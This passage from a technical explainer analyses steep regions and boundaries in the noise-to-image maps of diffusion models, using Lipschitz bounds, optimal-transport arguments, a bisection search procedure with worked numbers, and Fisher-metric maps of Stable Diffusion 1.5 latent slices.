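The number of dimensions affects the bound indirectly, through D, because pictures with more pixels tend to be further apart. One of their test sets consisted of noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 3 and a 7, with noise of 0.15 on each of 784 pixels. If the two originals differed by 1 in 60 of those pixels, the bound would be about 10^144. No computer could resolve a transition that narrow, so a trained model can't reproduce the distribution exactly.

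### What a gentler map produces instead

A map needs slopes this steep only to match the data exactly, including the few pictures in the sparse middle. A good approximation can be much less steep. For example, a map can give −1 for every noise below −0.01 and +1 for every noise above 0.01, with a straight line between. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, and only 0.8% of noises produce something between the modes.

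That is the best possible result for this slope. By the theorem of Salmona and colleagues, a map with Lipschitz constant L that splits its outputs equally between two groups a distance D apart must send at least about 0.4D/L of the noise into the gap. Raising L to 10,000 would reduce this minimum to 0.008%. A model with two modes can therefore have a steep region, produce intermediate images, or do some of both. It can also drop one of the modes.

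The older models that Salmona and colleagues tested, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network, did worst. Both turn noise into an output in a single pass. On data from two Gaussians centered at −10 and +10 with standard deviation 1, the autoencoder produced outputs in the gap between them, and the adversarial network missed parts of the distribution. Reproducing those data exactly would take a slope of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. As the Gaussians moved apart, the slopes of both networks fell far short of what was required.

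The diffusion model kept the modes separate even though its network had a comparatively small Lipschitz constant, probably because it applies the network repeatedly. A slope of 54,000 requires only a factor of 1.24 at each of 50 steps. On the two digits, the model produced clean modes but in the wrong proportions. The sampler also added fresh noise at every step, so these experiments don't measure the slope of a deterministic generative map.

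Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off more directly in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, using deterministic samplers that produced paths for a simulated agent rather than pictures. The agent could get around obstacles in several valid ways, but a path that blended two of them was usually invalid. The researchers measured how steeply the output changed between modes, relative to the distance between those modes, and how much of the transition consisted of invalid "bridge" outputs.

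| Task | Valid routes | Relative steepness | Bridge fraction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The gentler maps had wide bridges and often failed, which fits the theory. But the two difficult tasks also had many more routes, so the comparison doesn't isolate steepness as the cause. Datres and colleagues derived a limit on the number of modes that a map with a given Lipschitz constant can cover. The limit shows that some steepness is necessary, but it is too loose to predict how much a trained model will have. For a map to give each of 16 modes more than 1% of the probability, the limit requires a relative steepness of only 0.03, about a sixtieth of the lowest value in the table.

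An earlier study includes both a continuous transition and a jump across a gap. Kreis, Dockhorn and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Diffusion Models of Cryo-EM Structures*, trained diffusion models on short numerical codes that describe the shapes of proteins. They ran a deterministic sampler backwards from two codes to find the starting noise for each, then moved between the two noises in equal steps and ran the sampler forwards from each point. For the spike protein of the coronavirus, the shape changed smoothly from open to closed. For a synthetic dataset whose codes had empty regions between them, the output jumped across an empty region, and no sample landed inside it. Kreis and colleagues interpreted this jump as a sharp transition that the model had learned correctly.

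### Are lions and mountains really separate?

The argument depends on how rare intermediate images are, and nobody has settled this for photographs. Lobashev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that natural images lie on several disjoint surfaces of different dimensions. Salmona and colleagues considered the question open and suggested that the success of single-pass models on celebrity faces might mean that such collections have no well-separated modes.

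The argument also works when lion and mountain images are connected. A chain of plausible photographs could start with a close-up of a lion and pull back until the animal is a speck on a mountainside. The density between the two kinds is then above zero everywhere, but the map must still be steep if the chain as a whole is rare enough. If a prompt makes pictures of a lion in front of a mountain common, the transition can be gradual. The relevant distribution is the one the sampler produces for a given prompt and guidance setting, not the distribution of all photographs.

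The mode-coverage argument doesn't determine the location or shape of the steep regions, and it only weakly constrains their number. The inequality would hold whether a boundary was a flat sheet or something very intricate.

### Splits within splits

In *Caffarelli Regularity and Hierarchical Phase Boundaries in Diffusion Model Latent Space*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues tried to explain how a system of boundaries develops during sampling. In their experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, coarse boundaries appeared at high noise levels, and finer ones appeared later inside the regions marked off by the coarse ones. They explain this using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible.

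For the squared distance, the best plan is the Brenier map, which is the gradient of a convex function. If the densities are well behaved and the target region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then by regularity theory the map is smooth. Two separate islands do not form a convex region. To fill both, the map has to tear the source apart along a surface, sending points on either side to different islands. The convex function has a crease along this surface, called the singular set. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Regularity of singular set in optimal transportation*, treat two disjoint convex regions as the basic model of such tearing and show that the singular set is a smooth surface under suitable conditions.

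The workshop paper applies this to denoising as follows:

1. Divide the sampling run into many short steps between successive noise levels, and approximate each step by a Brenier map.
2. Whenever one mode splits in two during a step, the target is no longer convex and that step's map has a singular set.
3. Trace each singular set back through the earlier steps to the starting noise. The union of all these traces is the full set of boundaries.

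Each split adds boundaries to the union, and nothing removes the earlier ones. The splits form a tree. For example, pictures might first divide into animals and landscapes, and the animals later into lions and cats.

The first step rests on a separate theorem about adding a small amount of Gaussian noise with variance ε to a smooth density ρ. The Brenier map from the original density to the blurred one is approximately

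T(x) = x − (ε/2) · ∇ log ρ(x)

with an average error of order ε². This is reassuring, because the correction is the score that diffusion models learn. But the theorem assumes that ρ stays above some positive constant everywhere in an infinite space. No probability density can do that, since even the lowest constant floor would add up to an infinite total. A different condition might repair the proof, so this is a gap in the argument and not a refutation.

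The second step has a more serious problem. The support of a distribution is the region where its density is positive, and a singular set can arise only if the target's support is non-convex. Adding any amount of Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, so the support becomes the whole space, which is convex. The paper's own proof uses this positivity at every noise level above zero, but then treats the next distribution as if its support had split. The density does develop two peaks with a valley between them, but it stays positive in the valley.

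True tears can therefore arise only when the noise level reaches zero, and only if the data have real gaps. Suppose the mountains filled the interval from −1.2 to −0.8 and the lions filled 0.8 to 1.2, with nothing in between. The exact map would then jump at z = 0, but stopping the sampler just before the noise reached zero would give a continuous curve.

The error estimates can't support the stronger conclusion, because they are averages over all pictures. An approximation can be very good on average and still have a jump that the real map lacks. For example, the two-Gaussian map with s = 0.2 is steep where its output is between −0.5 and 0.5. Replacing that steep part with a jump between those values changes the output for only 0.6% of noises, and the root-mean-square difference is below 0.04.

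### Continuous maps with enormous slopes

Several results confirm that smoothed data give continuous maps. The exponential bound from CCS limits the factor by which two runs can move apart, provided the slope of the velocity adds up to a finite total. *MOSS* (2026), a paper on flow models for robots, also applies this reasoning in reverse, so two runs can't move closer together by more than that factor. Different noises therefore always give different outputs, even if the outputs look similar. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) shows that the probability-flow map has a finite Lipschitz constant under fairly weak smoothness conditions on the data density.

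Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models*, calculate an explicit upper limit on the map's slope for Gaussian mixtures in any number of dimensions. The exponent in their formula grows with the squared distance between modes divided by their variance. For the two-Gaussian example with s = 0.2, the formula gives about 1.3 million, 25 times the true maximum slope. Gao and colleagues warn that this is only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove that the map is steep. The proof comes from the lower bound of Salmona and colleagues.

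Real samplers are continuous for a simpler reason. The usual building blocks of neural networks are continuous functions, and a sampler applies them a finite number of times, so a true tear is impossible, at least before the computer rounds its numbers. Continuity doesn't guarantee a useful limit on the slope, however, and with rounding, an experiment can't distinguish a tear from a transition narrower than the smallest step the number format allows. "Divergent Lipschitz constant" is best taken to mean that the measured slope keeps rising as the step shrinks, down to the limit of numerical precision.

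With steep regions in place of tears, much of the hierarchical account survives, and the two-Gaussian example shows why coarse splits come first. Put the modes at −a and +a. The density of the noisy data develops two peaks when the signal fraction exceeds

ᾱ = 1/(a² + 1 − s²)

For s = 0.2, this happens at ᾱ = 0.01 if a = 10, at 0.51 if a = 1, and at 0.83 if a = 0.5. Since ᾱ rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, widely separated kinds of picture split early and similar ones split late. If two main kinds of picture each contain two subkinds, and all four subkinds are equally common, the one-dimensional map has boundaries at z = −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The boundary at 0 forms first if the main kinds are further apart than the subkinds.

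This explains why steep regions form a tree, but not why they can have intricate shapes. In one dimension every boundary is a point, and Chen and Liu's result gives a smooth surface for a single tear. The fractal boundaries that Lobashev and colleagues reported in 2025 need further explanation. Perhaps they arise because many successive steps fold and stretch the noise space.

### Sensitivity to time is a different problem

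Diffusion models have another well-known Lipschitz problem. The denoising network takes a noisy array x and a time t, and its output can be sensitive to x at fixed t or to t at fixed x. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied sensitivity to t in *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* and found that the network's slope in t grows without bound as t approaches zero, the clean end of the process.

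In the older diffusion models, the noise schedule causes the rapid change. The noise in the mixture has the weight √(1−ᾱ), and under the common schedules the rate at which this weight changes with t grows without limit toward the clean end. The output of a network that predicts the noise therefore has to change rapidly there too. Yang and colleagues saw this in a network trained on faces.

Their simplest example shows that this does not depend on separate modes. Suppose the data have a standard normal distribution. The correct noise estimate is then √(1−ᾱ) · x, and its slope in t is infinite at the clean end. But the noise and the data have the same distribution, so the probability-flow velocity is zero and the generative map is G(z) = z, which has slope 1 everywhere and no steep regions.

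The remedy is also different. Yang and colleagues divided the troublesome period into short intervals and gave the network a single time value for each. On a collection of faces, this improved the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 6.88 to 4.22. It also made the network less sensitive to changes in a nearly finished array. With a perturbation of size 0.2, the ordinary model's error was 42% larger than the modified model's. So the two kinds of sensitivity can interact in a trained network. But sharing time values can't remove the steepness that separate modes require, because the lower bound depends only on the noise, the data and the map between them, not on how the network receives the time.

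## How bisection search finds a steep region

If lions and mountains are separate kinds of picture, the generative map has to be steep somewhere between them, but the theory doesn't specify where. Bisection can find a steep region with little computation. It starts from two noises that produce different pictures and repeatedly halves the path between them, each time keeping a half in which the picture changes. Twenty halvings shorten the path by a factor of about a million.

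### Why random steps miss the boundary

In the simplest case, the boundary would be a flat sheet through the centre of Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise space, with noises that produce lions on one side and noises that produce mountains on the other. If n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the sheet, the distance from a noise z to the sheet is |n·z|. The number n·z is a weighted sum of independent standard normal numbers, and the squared weights add up to 1, so n·z is also a standard normal number, however many dimensions there are. Half of all standard normal numbers lie between −0.67 and 0.67, so half of all noises lie within 0.67 of the boundary, which is about 0.5% of a noise's typical length of 128.

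A random step of that size still hardly ever gets across. A step of length 1 in a random direction spreads over 16,384 dimensions, so its component along n has a standard deviation of 1/√16,384 = 1/128, or 0.0078. The average size of that component, ignoring its sign, is 0.8 times as much, or 0.0062. The step crosses the sheet only if the noise starts within that distance of it, on the side the step is leaving. Near the sheet, each unit of distance holds 0.399 of the probability (the height of the normal curve at zero), so the chance of a crossing is

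0.399 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.0025

or about one in 400.

Trying another random step from the same noise doesn't help much. For the median noise, the step's component along n would have to be 86 times its standard deviation to cross the boundary, which will never happen. A step of length 0.67 straight along n would always work, but nobody knows n in advance. The few crossings come almost entirely from noises that already lie within about 0.02 of the boundary.

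If the sheet cuts off only 10% of the noise, the median distance rises to about 1.3 and the chance of a crossing falls to 0.11%. If the boundary divides the noise equally but isn't flat, the median distance must be less than 0.67, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

Large jumps work much better. Two independent noises fall on opposite sides of the central sheet half the time, so it takes very few images to find one noise that produces a lion and another that produces a mountain. The remaining problem is to shrink the distance between the two noises.

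### The procedure

Bisection is a standard method for solving equations numerically. Applied to starting noise, it works as follows:

1. Draw two noises, rescale them to the same length and generate a picture from each. If both pictures show the same kind of thing, replace one of the noises and try again.
2. Find the noise halfway along the arc between them. For two noises of equal length, this is their sum, rescaled to that length.
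3. Generate a picture from this midpoint.
4. Keep either the half of the path before the midpoint or the half after it.
5. Treat the ends of that half as the new pair, called the bracket, and return to step 2.

The prompt and the sampler settings stay the same throughout. Each halving needs only one new picture, because the pictures at the ends already exist.

One rule for step 4 is to label each picture, by eye or with an image classifier, and keep the half whose ends have different labels. If the midpoint shows a lion, the search keeps the half that runs from there to the mountain. If it shows a third thing, such as a lake, each half has different labels at its ends, so the search can keep either.

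The other option is to compute the feature distance across each half and keep the half with the larger distance. This needs no list of categories, so it can also find abrupt changes within a category, such as a lion turning to face the other way.

### Why the slope cannot fall

The feature-distance rule comes with a guarantee. Let A and B be the feature vectors of the pictures at the two ends, and M that of the picture at the midpoint. The triangle inequality gives

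‖A − B‖ ≤ ‖A − M‖ + ‖M − B‖

The two distances on the right can't both be less than half of ‖A − B‖, because their sum would then be too small. The larger one is therefore at least half of ‖A − B‖. If d is the length of the path, the half that the search keeps has length d/2, and its secant slope is at least

(½ ‖A − B‖) / (d/2) = ‖A − B‖ / d

which is the slope before the halving. The slope can stay the same or rise, but it can't fall.

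The proof assumes that d is measured along the path. If the path is an arc and the experimenter uses straight-line distances instead, the slope can drop by up to 8% at the first halving and by 10% over the whole search. This is because a quarter-circle between two noises of length 128 is 201 long, while the straight line between them is 181.

The feature distance must also obey the triangle inequality, and some common measures don't. One minus the cosine similarity is 0.5 for vectors 60 degrees apart but only 0.13 for vectors 30 degrees apart, so two 30-degree steps add up to much less than one 60-degree step. LPIPS has the same problem because it adds up squared differences. Taking the square root of either measure fixes this.

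The label rule has no such guarantee. If a lion gradually shrinks into a mountainside, a classifier still has to switch from "lion" to "mountain" at some point. Bisection will find that point, but the pictures on either side of it will be almost identical. It is therefore best to record the feature distance at every halving, even when labels decide which half to keep.

Those distances show whether the search has found a steep region. Where the picture changes smoothly, halving the bracket halves the difference between its two pictures, so the slope stays constant. At a boundary, the difference stays about the same, so each halving roughly doubles the slope. For example, a picture of a mountain and a picture of a lion might be 0.8 apart in CLIP distance. After 20 halvings, the pictures at the ends of the bracket will be less than a millionth apart if the picture changes evenly along the path,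 but still around 0.8 apart if they still show a mountain and a lion.

### A worked run

The two-Gaussian map from the previous section makes a good test because we know its steepest slope, which is about 53,700 at z = 0 when s = 0.2. The run below starts from z = −1 and z = 1.3 because symmetrical endpoints would put the first midpoint exactly on the boundary.

| Halvings | Bracket | Outputs at the ends | Output distance | Secant slope |
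|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1.3 | −1.095 and 1.173 | 2.27 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −1 to 0.15 | −1.095 and 0.764 | 1.86 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.425 to 0.15 | −0.912 and 0.764 | 1.68 | 2.9 |
| 3 | −0.138 to 0.15 | −0.754 and 0.764 | 1.52 | 5.3 |
| 4 | −0.138 to 0.00625 | −0.754 and 0.485 | 1.24 | 8.6 |
| 8 | −0.0027 to 0.0063 | −0.430 and 0.485 | 0.91 | 102 |
| 12 | −0.00049 to 0.00007 | −0.328 and 0.229 | 0.56 | 990 |
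| 16 | −32 to 3.1 millionths | −0.190 and 0.086 | 0.28 | 7,900 |
| 20 | −1.3 to 0.86 millionths | −0.054 and 0.040 | 0.094 | 43,000 |
| 22 | −0.24 to 0.31 millionths | −0.013 and 0.016 | 0.029 | 52,500 |
| 24 | −0.10 to 0.04 millionths | −0.005 and 0.002 | 0.0073 | 53,500 |

The two rules choose the same half every time. For most of the run, each halving multiplies the slope by about 1.8. The factor is a little below 2 because the outputs at the two ends also get slightly closer together. After about 20 halvings, the bracket is narrower than the steepest part of the curve, and the slope levels off. Between the last two rows, the output distance falls to a quarter while the slope rises by only 2%, as expected where the curve is smooth.

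The point where the slope levels off therefore gives the width of the transition, here about a millionth. Stopping earlier gives only a lower bound on the maximum slope, sometimes a very loose one. After 12 halvings, the slope is 990, which is a thousand times its starting value but less than a fiftieth of the maximum.

### What a search costs

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20 halvings shrink the usual distance between two noises from 181 to about 0.0002. The search generates 22 pictures, one for each end and one for each midpoint. If the prompt yields two equally common kinds of picture, finding a starting pair with one of each takes one more picture on average. Ordinary guidance runs the network twice per step, so 22 pictures at 50 sampling steps take 2 × 50 × 22 = 2,200 runs. If the final pair of pictures still differs by 0.8 in CLIP distance, the secant slope is about 4,000, up from 0.004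 at the start.

The pictures have to be generated one after another, because each midpoint depends on the previous result. Someone whose hardware can generate three pictures at once can divide the path into quarters instead. Ten rounds then narrow the path as much as 20 halvings, using 32 pictures. The guarantee still holds, since at least one of the four quarters must contain at least a quarter of the change.

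### The path crosses at a shallow angle

Bisection finds the slope along the path, which may be far smaller than the slope straight across the boundary. For the flat sheet, two noises on opposite sides are 181 apart but differ by only about 1.6 on average in the direction of n, so the path between them typically crosses the boundary at an angle of about half a degree.

Each step along the path therefore brings the noise closer to the boundary by only about 1% of the step's length. When the bracket has shrunk to 0.0002, its ends are only about 0.000002 apart in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If the picture depends only on position in that direction near the boundary, the slope straight across is around 100 times the slope measured along the path. Two searches can therefore give quite different slopes for the same boundary because their paths cross it at different angles.

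### Paths with several boundaries

One search finds at most one boundary. If a path starts at a lion, passes through mountains and returns to lions, both ends have the same label, so a search using the label rule can't start. If a path crosses between lions and mountains three times, the search finds one crossing and doesn't show that the other two exist.

Such paths may be common. In the tree of boundaries that Lobashev and colleagues described, a path from a landscape to an animal might also cross a boundary between one animal and another.

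The feature-distance rule can also miss an abrupt change. Suppose the picture changes gradually by 0.6 over the first half of a path, then jumps by 0.4 somewhere in the second half. The rule keeps the first half because its total change is larger, and so discards the jump. The slope rises by a fifth at this halving and then stays constant. The constant slope shows that the search has failed to find a steep region, but it doesn't show that the path has none.

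To remedy this, the search can start with 17 evenly spaced pictures, which divide the path into 16 intervals, and then bisect every interval whose ends differ. If three crossings fall in separate intervals, reaching the same final spacing as before takes 17 + 3 × 16 = 65 pictures. The search can still miss two crossings within one interval, because the interval's ends can match.

Bisection also can't show whether a boundary is smooth or fractal, because that takes pictures from a whole neighbourhood of starting noises. A fractal boundary might cross the path many times within every bracket, however small, but the search tests only one midpoint at a time. With either kind of boundary, it finds a bracket with a lion at one end and a mountain at the other, and the slope keeps doubling.

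### What counts as a different picture

The result depends on the network that compares the pictures. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* shows this in a related measurement. It used a classifier's log-odds, a score for how strongly the classifier favours one class over another, to find the noise level at which a population of half-finished images splits into two groups. Replacing the score with a squashed version, tanh(score/2), would move every such noise level, by a median factor of 4.5. The order in which different pairs of classes split was much more robust, with a correlation of 0.96 between two classifiers of different designs.

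Squashing the score would not affect bisection by labels, because tanh(score/2) has the same sign as the score. But it could change which half has the larger feature distance, because it shrinks differences between confident scores more than differences near zero. However, bisection by labels can only find boundaries between the classifier's categories, so a classifier whose only categories are "animal" and "landscape" can't find a boundary between lions and cats.

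Lobashev and colleagues report that the boundaries in Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in place with every feature extractor they tried. But when they trained a network, U²-Net, to predict where in the latent slice a picture came from, the landscape they reconstructed from its predictions was smooth. The network could locate pictures exactly, whatever their subject, so it distinguished two slightly different lions as well as a lion and a mountain. A search for changes of subject needs a feature distance that treats the two lions as similar.

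### Fresh noise, hardware and rounding

When a sampler adds fresh noise, the same starting noise can produce a lion on one run and not on another, so its label isn't fixed. Estimating the probability of a lion takes repeated runs. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* restarted the sampler 12 times from each half-finished image, 46,080 times in all, and counted the outcome as settled only if at least 11 of the 12 results agreed.

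With 12 runs per point, a 20-step bisection would take 264 pictures instead of 22, and it would still sometimes misclassify points near the boundary. If the true probability of a lion is 60%, a majority vote among 12 runs gives the wrong answer 16% of the time and a tie another 18%. Reusing the same later noise in every run makes the sampler deterministic again, so each point needs only one picture. The boundary found this way is specific to that set of later draws and may move with a different set.

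Even a deterministic sampler may not repeat its results exactly. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and a graphics processor may change that order between runs or when the batch size changes. In a steep region, these tiny differences can grow until they are visible. Generating each end picture twice from the same noise shows how large this effect is. If the repeats differ as much as the two ends do, the bracket is too small to give useful information.

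Rounding also limits the search more directly. Half precision, a common 16-bit format for running image models, stores numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.001. The corresponding entries of two independent noises typically differ by about 1.4. Ten halvings reduce this difference to about 0.0014, close to the step size, and after that most midpoint entries round to a value already at one of the ends. Single precision has steps of about 0.0000001 in the same range and allows about 23 useful halvings. Entries don't all reach the limit at once, because both formats store smaller numbers in finer steps.

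A 20-step search therefore needs single precision throughout. Storing the noise in single precision isn't enough if the network converts its input to half precision. In half precision, the bracket can't shrink much below a length of 0.2, so a CLIP distance of 0.8 across it would give a slope of only about 4. The two-Gaussian run didn't have this problem because its boundary was at zero, where floating-point numbers are extremely close together.

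This affects how to read the mountain-and-lion result, for which Lobashev and colleagues report self-similar patterns at scales from 10⁻⁵ down to a "float16 accuracy of 10⁻⁸". Float16, or half precision, has a spacing of about 10⁻³ near 1. The figure of 10⁻⁸ is closer to the smallest positive number the format can store, about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

If the noise reached the network in half precision, a step of 10⁻⁵ would have left more than nine-tenths of the 16,384 numbers unchanged and moved each of the others by a full rounding step. The noise would then have moved by roughly 0.01 rather than 0.002, and the slope between the mountain and the lion would be closer to 80 than 400. That is still about 20,000 times the slope between unrelated noises. But patterns at 10⁻⁸ would be hard to explain, because nearly every number in neighbouring arrays would be identical at that scale. A careful experimenter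 would compute the distance between the rounded arrays that the network receives.

### Grids and gradients

The main alternative to bisection is to generate pictures on a grid. Spacing them one millionth of a path apart takes a million pictures, compared with 22 for bisection, and covering a two-dimensional slice that finely would take a trillion. Practical grids are much coarser. *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (2026) used a grid of 200 × 200 starting points to map the boundaries of the fractal produced by solving z³ = 1 with Newton's method. Each point took 50 steps of simple arithmetic, so all 40,000 took little computation. Generating that many pictures with a diffusion model takes substantial computation, and Lobashev and colleagues used 60,000 per slice.

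A grid shows how many boundaries there are and what shapes they have. It can also supply starting points for bisection. The workshop paper by Lobashev and colleagues shows pairs of grid points that are 0.01 apart on the slice but whose pictures diverge during sampling. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the starting noises for such a pair are roughly 2 apart, so 13 more halvings would bring them within about 0.0002 of each other. The paper estimated slopes from differences between neighbouring grid points, which can badly underestimate the slope of any transition narrower than the grid spacing.

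The Jacobian matrix J(z) gives the slope in every direction at a single noise z. *Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) uses it to diagnose sudden changes of content during image editing, separating how strongly the map stretches the space from how sharply it curves. Calculating the Jacobian exactly means tracing derivatives back through the entire sampling run. Lobashev and colleagues thought this required too much computation and used small finite differences instead, which they blame for high-frequency noise in their estimates.

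A derivative also describes the map only near the point where it is calculated. At z = −1, the two-Gaussian map has a slope of only 0.27, even though the slope reaches 53,700 one unit away. A search could move toward steeper slopes, but it would need derivatives of the slope, and in a real model it might stop at a small local maximum. Bisection needs no derivatives because it starts with evidence that the output changes somewhere along the path. Once bisection finds a point on the boundary, a derivative calculated there gives an estimate of the direction straight across it.

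Several methods search the noise space for better pictures rather than steep regions. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) describes zero-order search, which generates pictures from random neighbours of a noise, scores them and moves to the best-scoring neighbour. This method could search for steep regions if it scored neighbours by how much the picture changed, but it would be inefficient. With steps of length 1 and a flat boundary, only about one neighbour in 400 would cross the boundary.

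### Who has used bisection

No published study of image diffusion models appears to have used bisection to look for steep regions in the noise space. The procedure above applies textbook bisection to starting noise, and its compute requirements are calculated rather than measured. The workshop paper *Irregularities of Latent Space Geometry in Diffusion Models* reports steep regions in several newer models, but its abstract doesn't name a search method.

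The closest published method has almost the opposite purpose. In *IMPUS*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) turn one photograph gradually into another, using binary search to place the intermediate frames at equal LPIPS distances. They change the text representation along with the noise, after fine-tuning the model on the two photographs. They acknowledge that abrupt transitions remain when the photographs differ greatly in meaning.

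A steep region would explain this. Suppose the target is a frame at an LPIPS distance of 0.2 from the previous one, but the distance jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 within a tiny part of the path. No usable frame has the right distance, so the binary search fails to find a smooth transition, but it closes in on the jump and so locates the steep region.

*DiffMorpher* (2023), another morphing method, handles uneven change by measuring the perceptual distance between evenly spaced frames, then moving the frames closer together where the picture changes fastest. Its resolution depends on the original spacing because it doesn't measure where within an interval the change happens.

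He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, generated five evenly spaced images between pairs of prompts and found that one neighbouring pair often differed much more than the others. They place their frames using a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and tune its two parameters automatically. With the parameters limited to 15, the narrowest symmetrical distribution has a standard deviation of 0.09. This method can even out a moderately uneven transition, but it can't locate one that occupies a hundred-thousandth of the path.

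*Seed Travel*, a hobbyist add-on for Stable Diffusion by the programmer yownas, uses a similar idea. It makes videos by moving between the noises of two seeds, and it can make a second pass that adds frames wherever neighbouring ones differ too much. The instructions mention an "image halfway through", which suggests that it tries midpoints. They also say that the add-on has a minimum step size because some animations can't be smoothed out, however small the steps, and a single skip looks better than flicker. This observation is informal, but it matches the effect a steep region would have on a video.

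Bisection of this kind is an established research tool in fluid dynamics. A fluid between two plates sliding in opposite directions can flow smoothly or become turbulent, and some starting states lie very close to the boundary between these outcomes. *Does rare, noise-induced, bypass transition in plane Couette flow bypass instantons?* (2024) starts with one state that settles into smooth flow and a nearby one that becomes turbulent, then repeatedly tests mixtures of the two. It credits this method to Toh and Itano (2003). Each round continues to step 36. Thirty-six halvings would shrink the gap almost 70-billion-fold, far beyond what single precision allows.

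## Mapped boundaries in Stable Diffusion 1.5

Bisection finds one point on a boundary at a time. To see the shape of whole boundaries, Lobashev and colleagues generated pictures from points across a latent slice, a two-dimensional set of starting noises spanned by three random ones. They mapped three such slices for Dreamshaper 8, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 60,000 pictures for each.

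### The slices

A slice combines three independent noises z₀, z₁ and z₂:

z(α, β) = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀)

The experimenters drew α and β at random between 0 and 1, then rescaled each z to the usual length of a starting noise. Three corners of the square are the original noises, and the fourth is a rescaled z₁ + z₂ − z₀. Sixty thousand points fill the square about as densely as a 245 × 245 grid whose points are 0.004 apart. In the middle of the square, a step of that size moves the noise by about 0.9.

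The maps used the DDIM sampler with 50 steps, no fresh noise and a guidance strength of 5. The prompt was "High quality picture, 4k, detailed", and the negative prompt, which lists what guidance should steer away from, was "blurry, ugly, stock photo". Unusually, neither names a subject, so the starting noise alone determines whether the picture shows a lion, a mountain or something else. A prompt for a lion would probably remove the boundary between lions and mountains, though it might leave others, such as one between lions facing left and lions facing right.

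### From CLIP distances to a metric

A metric assigns a length to every small step, and the length can depend on where the step starts and which way it goes. Lobashev and colleagues wanted the Fisher metric, in which a step is long if it makes a big difference to the distribution of outputs. Write t for the pair (α, β) and p(x|t) for the distribution of pictures x at that point. The Fisher metric g then satisfies

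KL(p(x|t) ‖ p(x|t+dt)) ≈ ½ · dtᵀ g(t) dt

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily samples from one distribution can be told apart from samples from the other.

The metric has a simple form if the distributions belong to an exponential family, which means that

p(x|t) = exp(⟨t, f(x)⟩ − log Z(t))

for some function f. The term log Z(t), called the log-partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its matrix of second derivatives is the Fisher metric. In physics, log Z corresponds to the free energy, and a phase transition shows up as an abrupt change in its derivatives.

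The task is then to learn log Z from pictures. Suppose someone draws N samples at a hidden point t′ and asks which values of t could have produced them. Lobashev and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the N-th root of the answer (the posterior distribution of t) approaches exp(−D), where

D(t, t′) = log Z(t) − log Z(t′) − ⟨∇log Z(t′), t − t′⟩

D is the gap between log Z and its tangent at t′. If log Z bends sharply near t′, the gap grows quickly and the samples determine t precisely. If log Z is almost straight there, many values of t remain plausible.

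For the diffusion model, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compare the pictures from two points on the slice by their CLIP features E(x) and E(x′), and use exp(−½N‖E(x) − E(x′)‖²) as the approximate posterior.
2. Train a small neural network to represent log Z, so that the posteriors it implies match the ones from step 1.
3. Differentiate the network twice to get the metric.

Step 1 assumes that each starting noise produces a cloud of CLIP features with variance 1 in every direction. A deterministic sampler produces no cloud at all. Each noise gives exactly one picture, so two different pictures are perfectly distinguishable and the true Fisher metric is infinite. The assumed cloud makes it finite, and for Gaussian clouds of fixed size the Fisher metric works out as

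g = JᵀJ

where J holds the derivatives of the CLIP features with respect to α and β. For a deterministic sampler, then, the method is an indirect way of estimating how fast the CLIP features change along the slice.

Step 2 also adds some distortion. A metric on a two-dimensional slice consists of three functions, and the network must derive all three from the single function log Z. Lobashev and colleagues cite a theorem that any analytic metric on a surface can locally be derived from one function in this way. But the theorem allows a change of coordinates, and the network works in the fixed coordinates α and β, so in general it can only find a best fit. Lobashev and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem fails at the boundaries, where the metric isn't smooth.

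The network also uses ReLU units, which make log Z piecewise linear, so its first derivatives are constant within each piece and jump at the edges. Lobashev and colleagues found regions of constant derivative that matched visibly different kinds of picture. This match is informative because training determines where the pieces meet. The sharpness of the edges is weaker evidence, because a ReLU network would have sharp edges even if the true function were smooth.

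### Checks against known physics

Lobashev and colleagues tested the method on two physical models with known answers. One, the Ising model, is a lattice of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Its parameters are the temperature and an external magnetic field. With no field, the magnets go from ordered to disordered as the temperature rises past about 2.27. The test used 540,000 configurations of 128 × 128 magnets.

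The other model, TASEP (the totally asymmetric simple exclusion process), describes particles hopping in one direction along a row of sites, like cars on a single-lane road. Depending on how fast particles enter and leave, the row is sparse, crowded or at maximum flow. TASEP doesn't belong to an exponential family, so it is a test case where the method's main assumption doesn't hold.

For the Ising model, the typical error in the free energy was 0.088, compared with 0.098 for the better of two earlier methods. The advantage was much larger for the derivatives, which reveal a phase transition. The error was 0.11 against 0.48 for the derivative with respect to temperature, and 0.12 against 0.80 for the one with respect to the field. For TASEP, the errors were 0.011 for the free energy and about 0.12 and 0.11 for its two derivatives.

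These results support the step that learns log Z, but they don't test the use of CLIP, because for the physical models the researchers trained a network, U²-Net, to infer the parameters directly from the configurations. The reported errors also cover only first derivatives, while the metric consists of second derivatives, which are harder to estimate.

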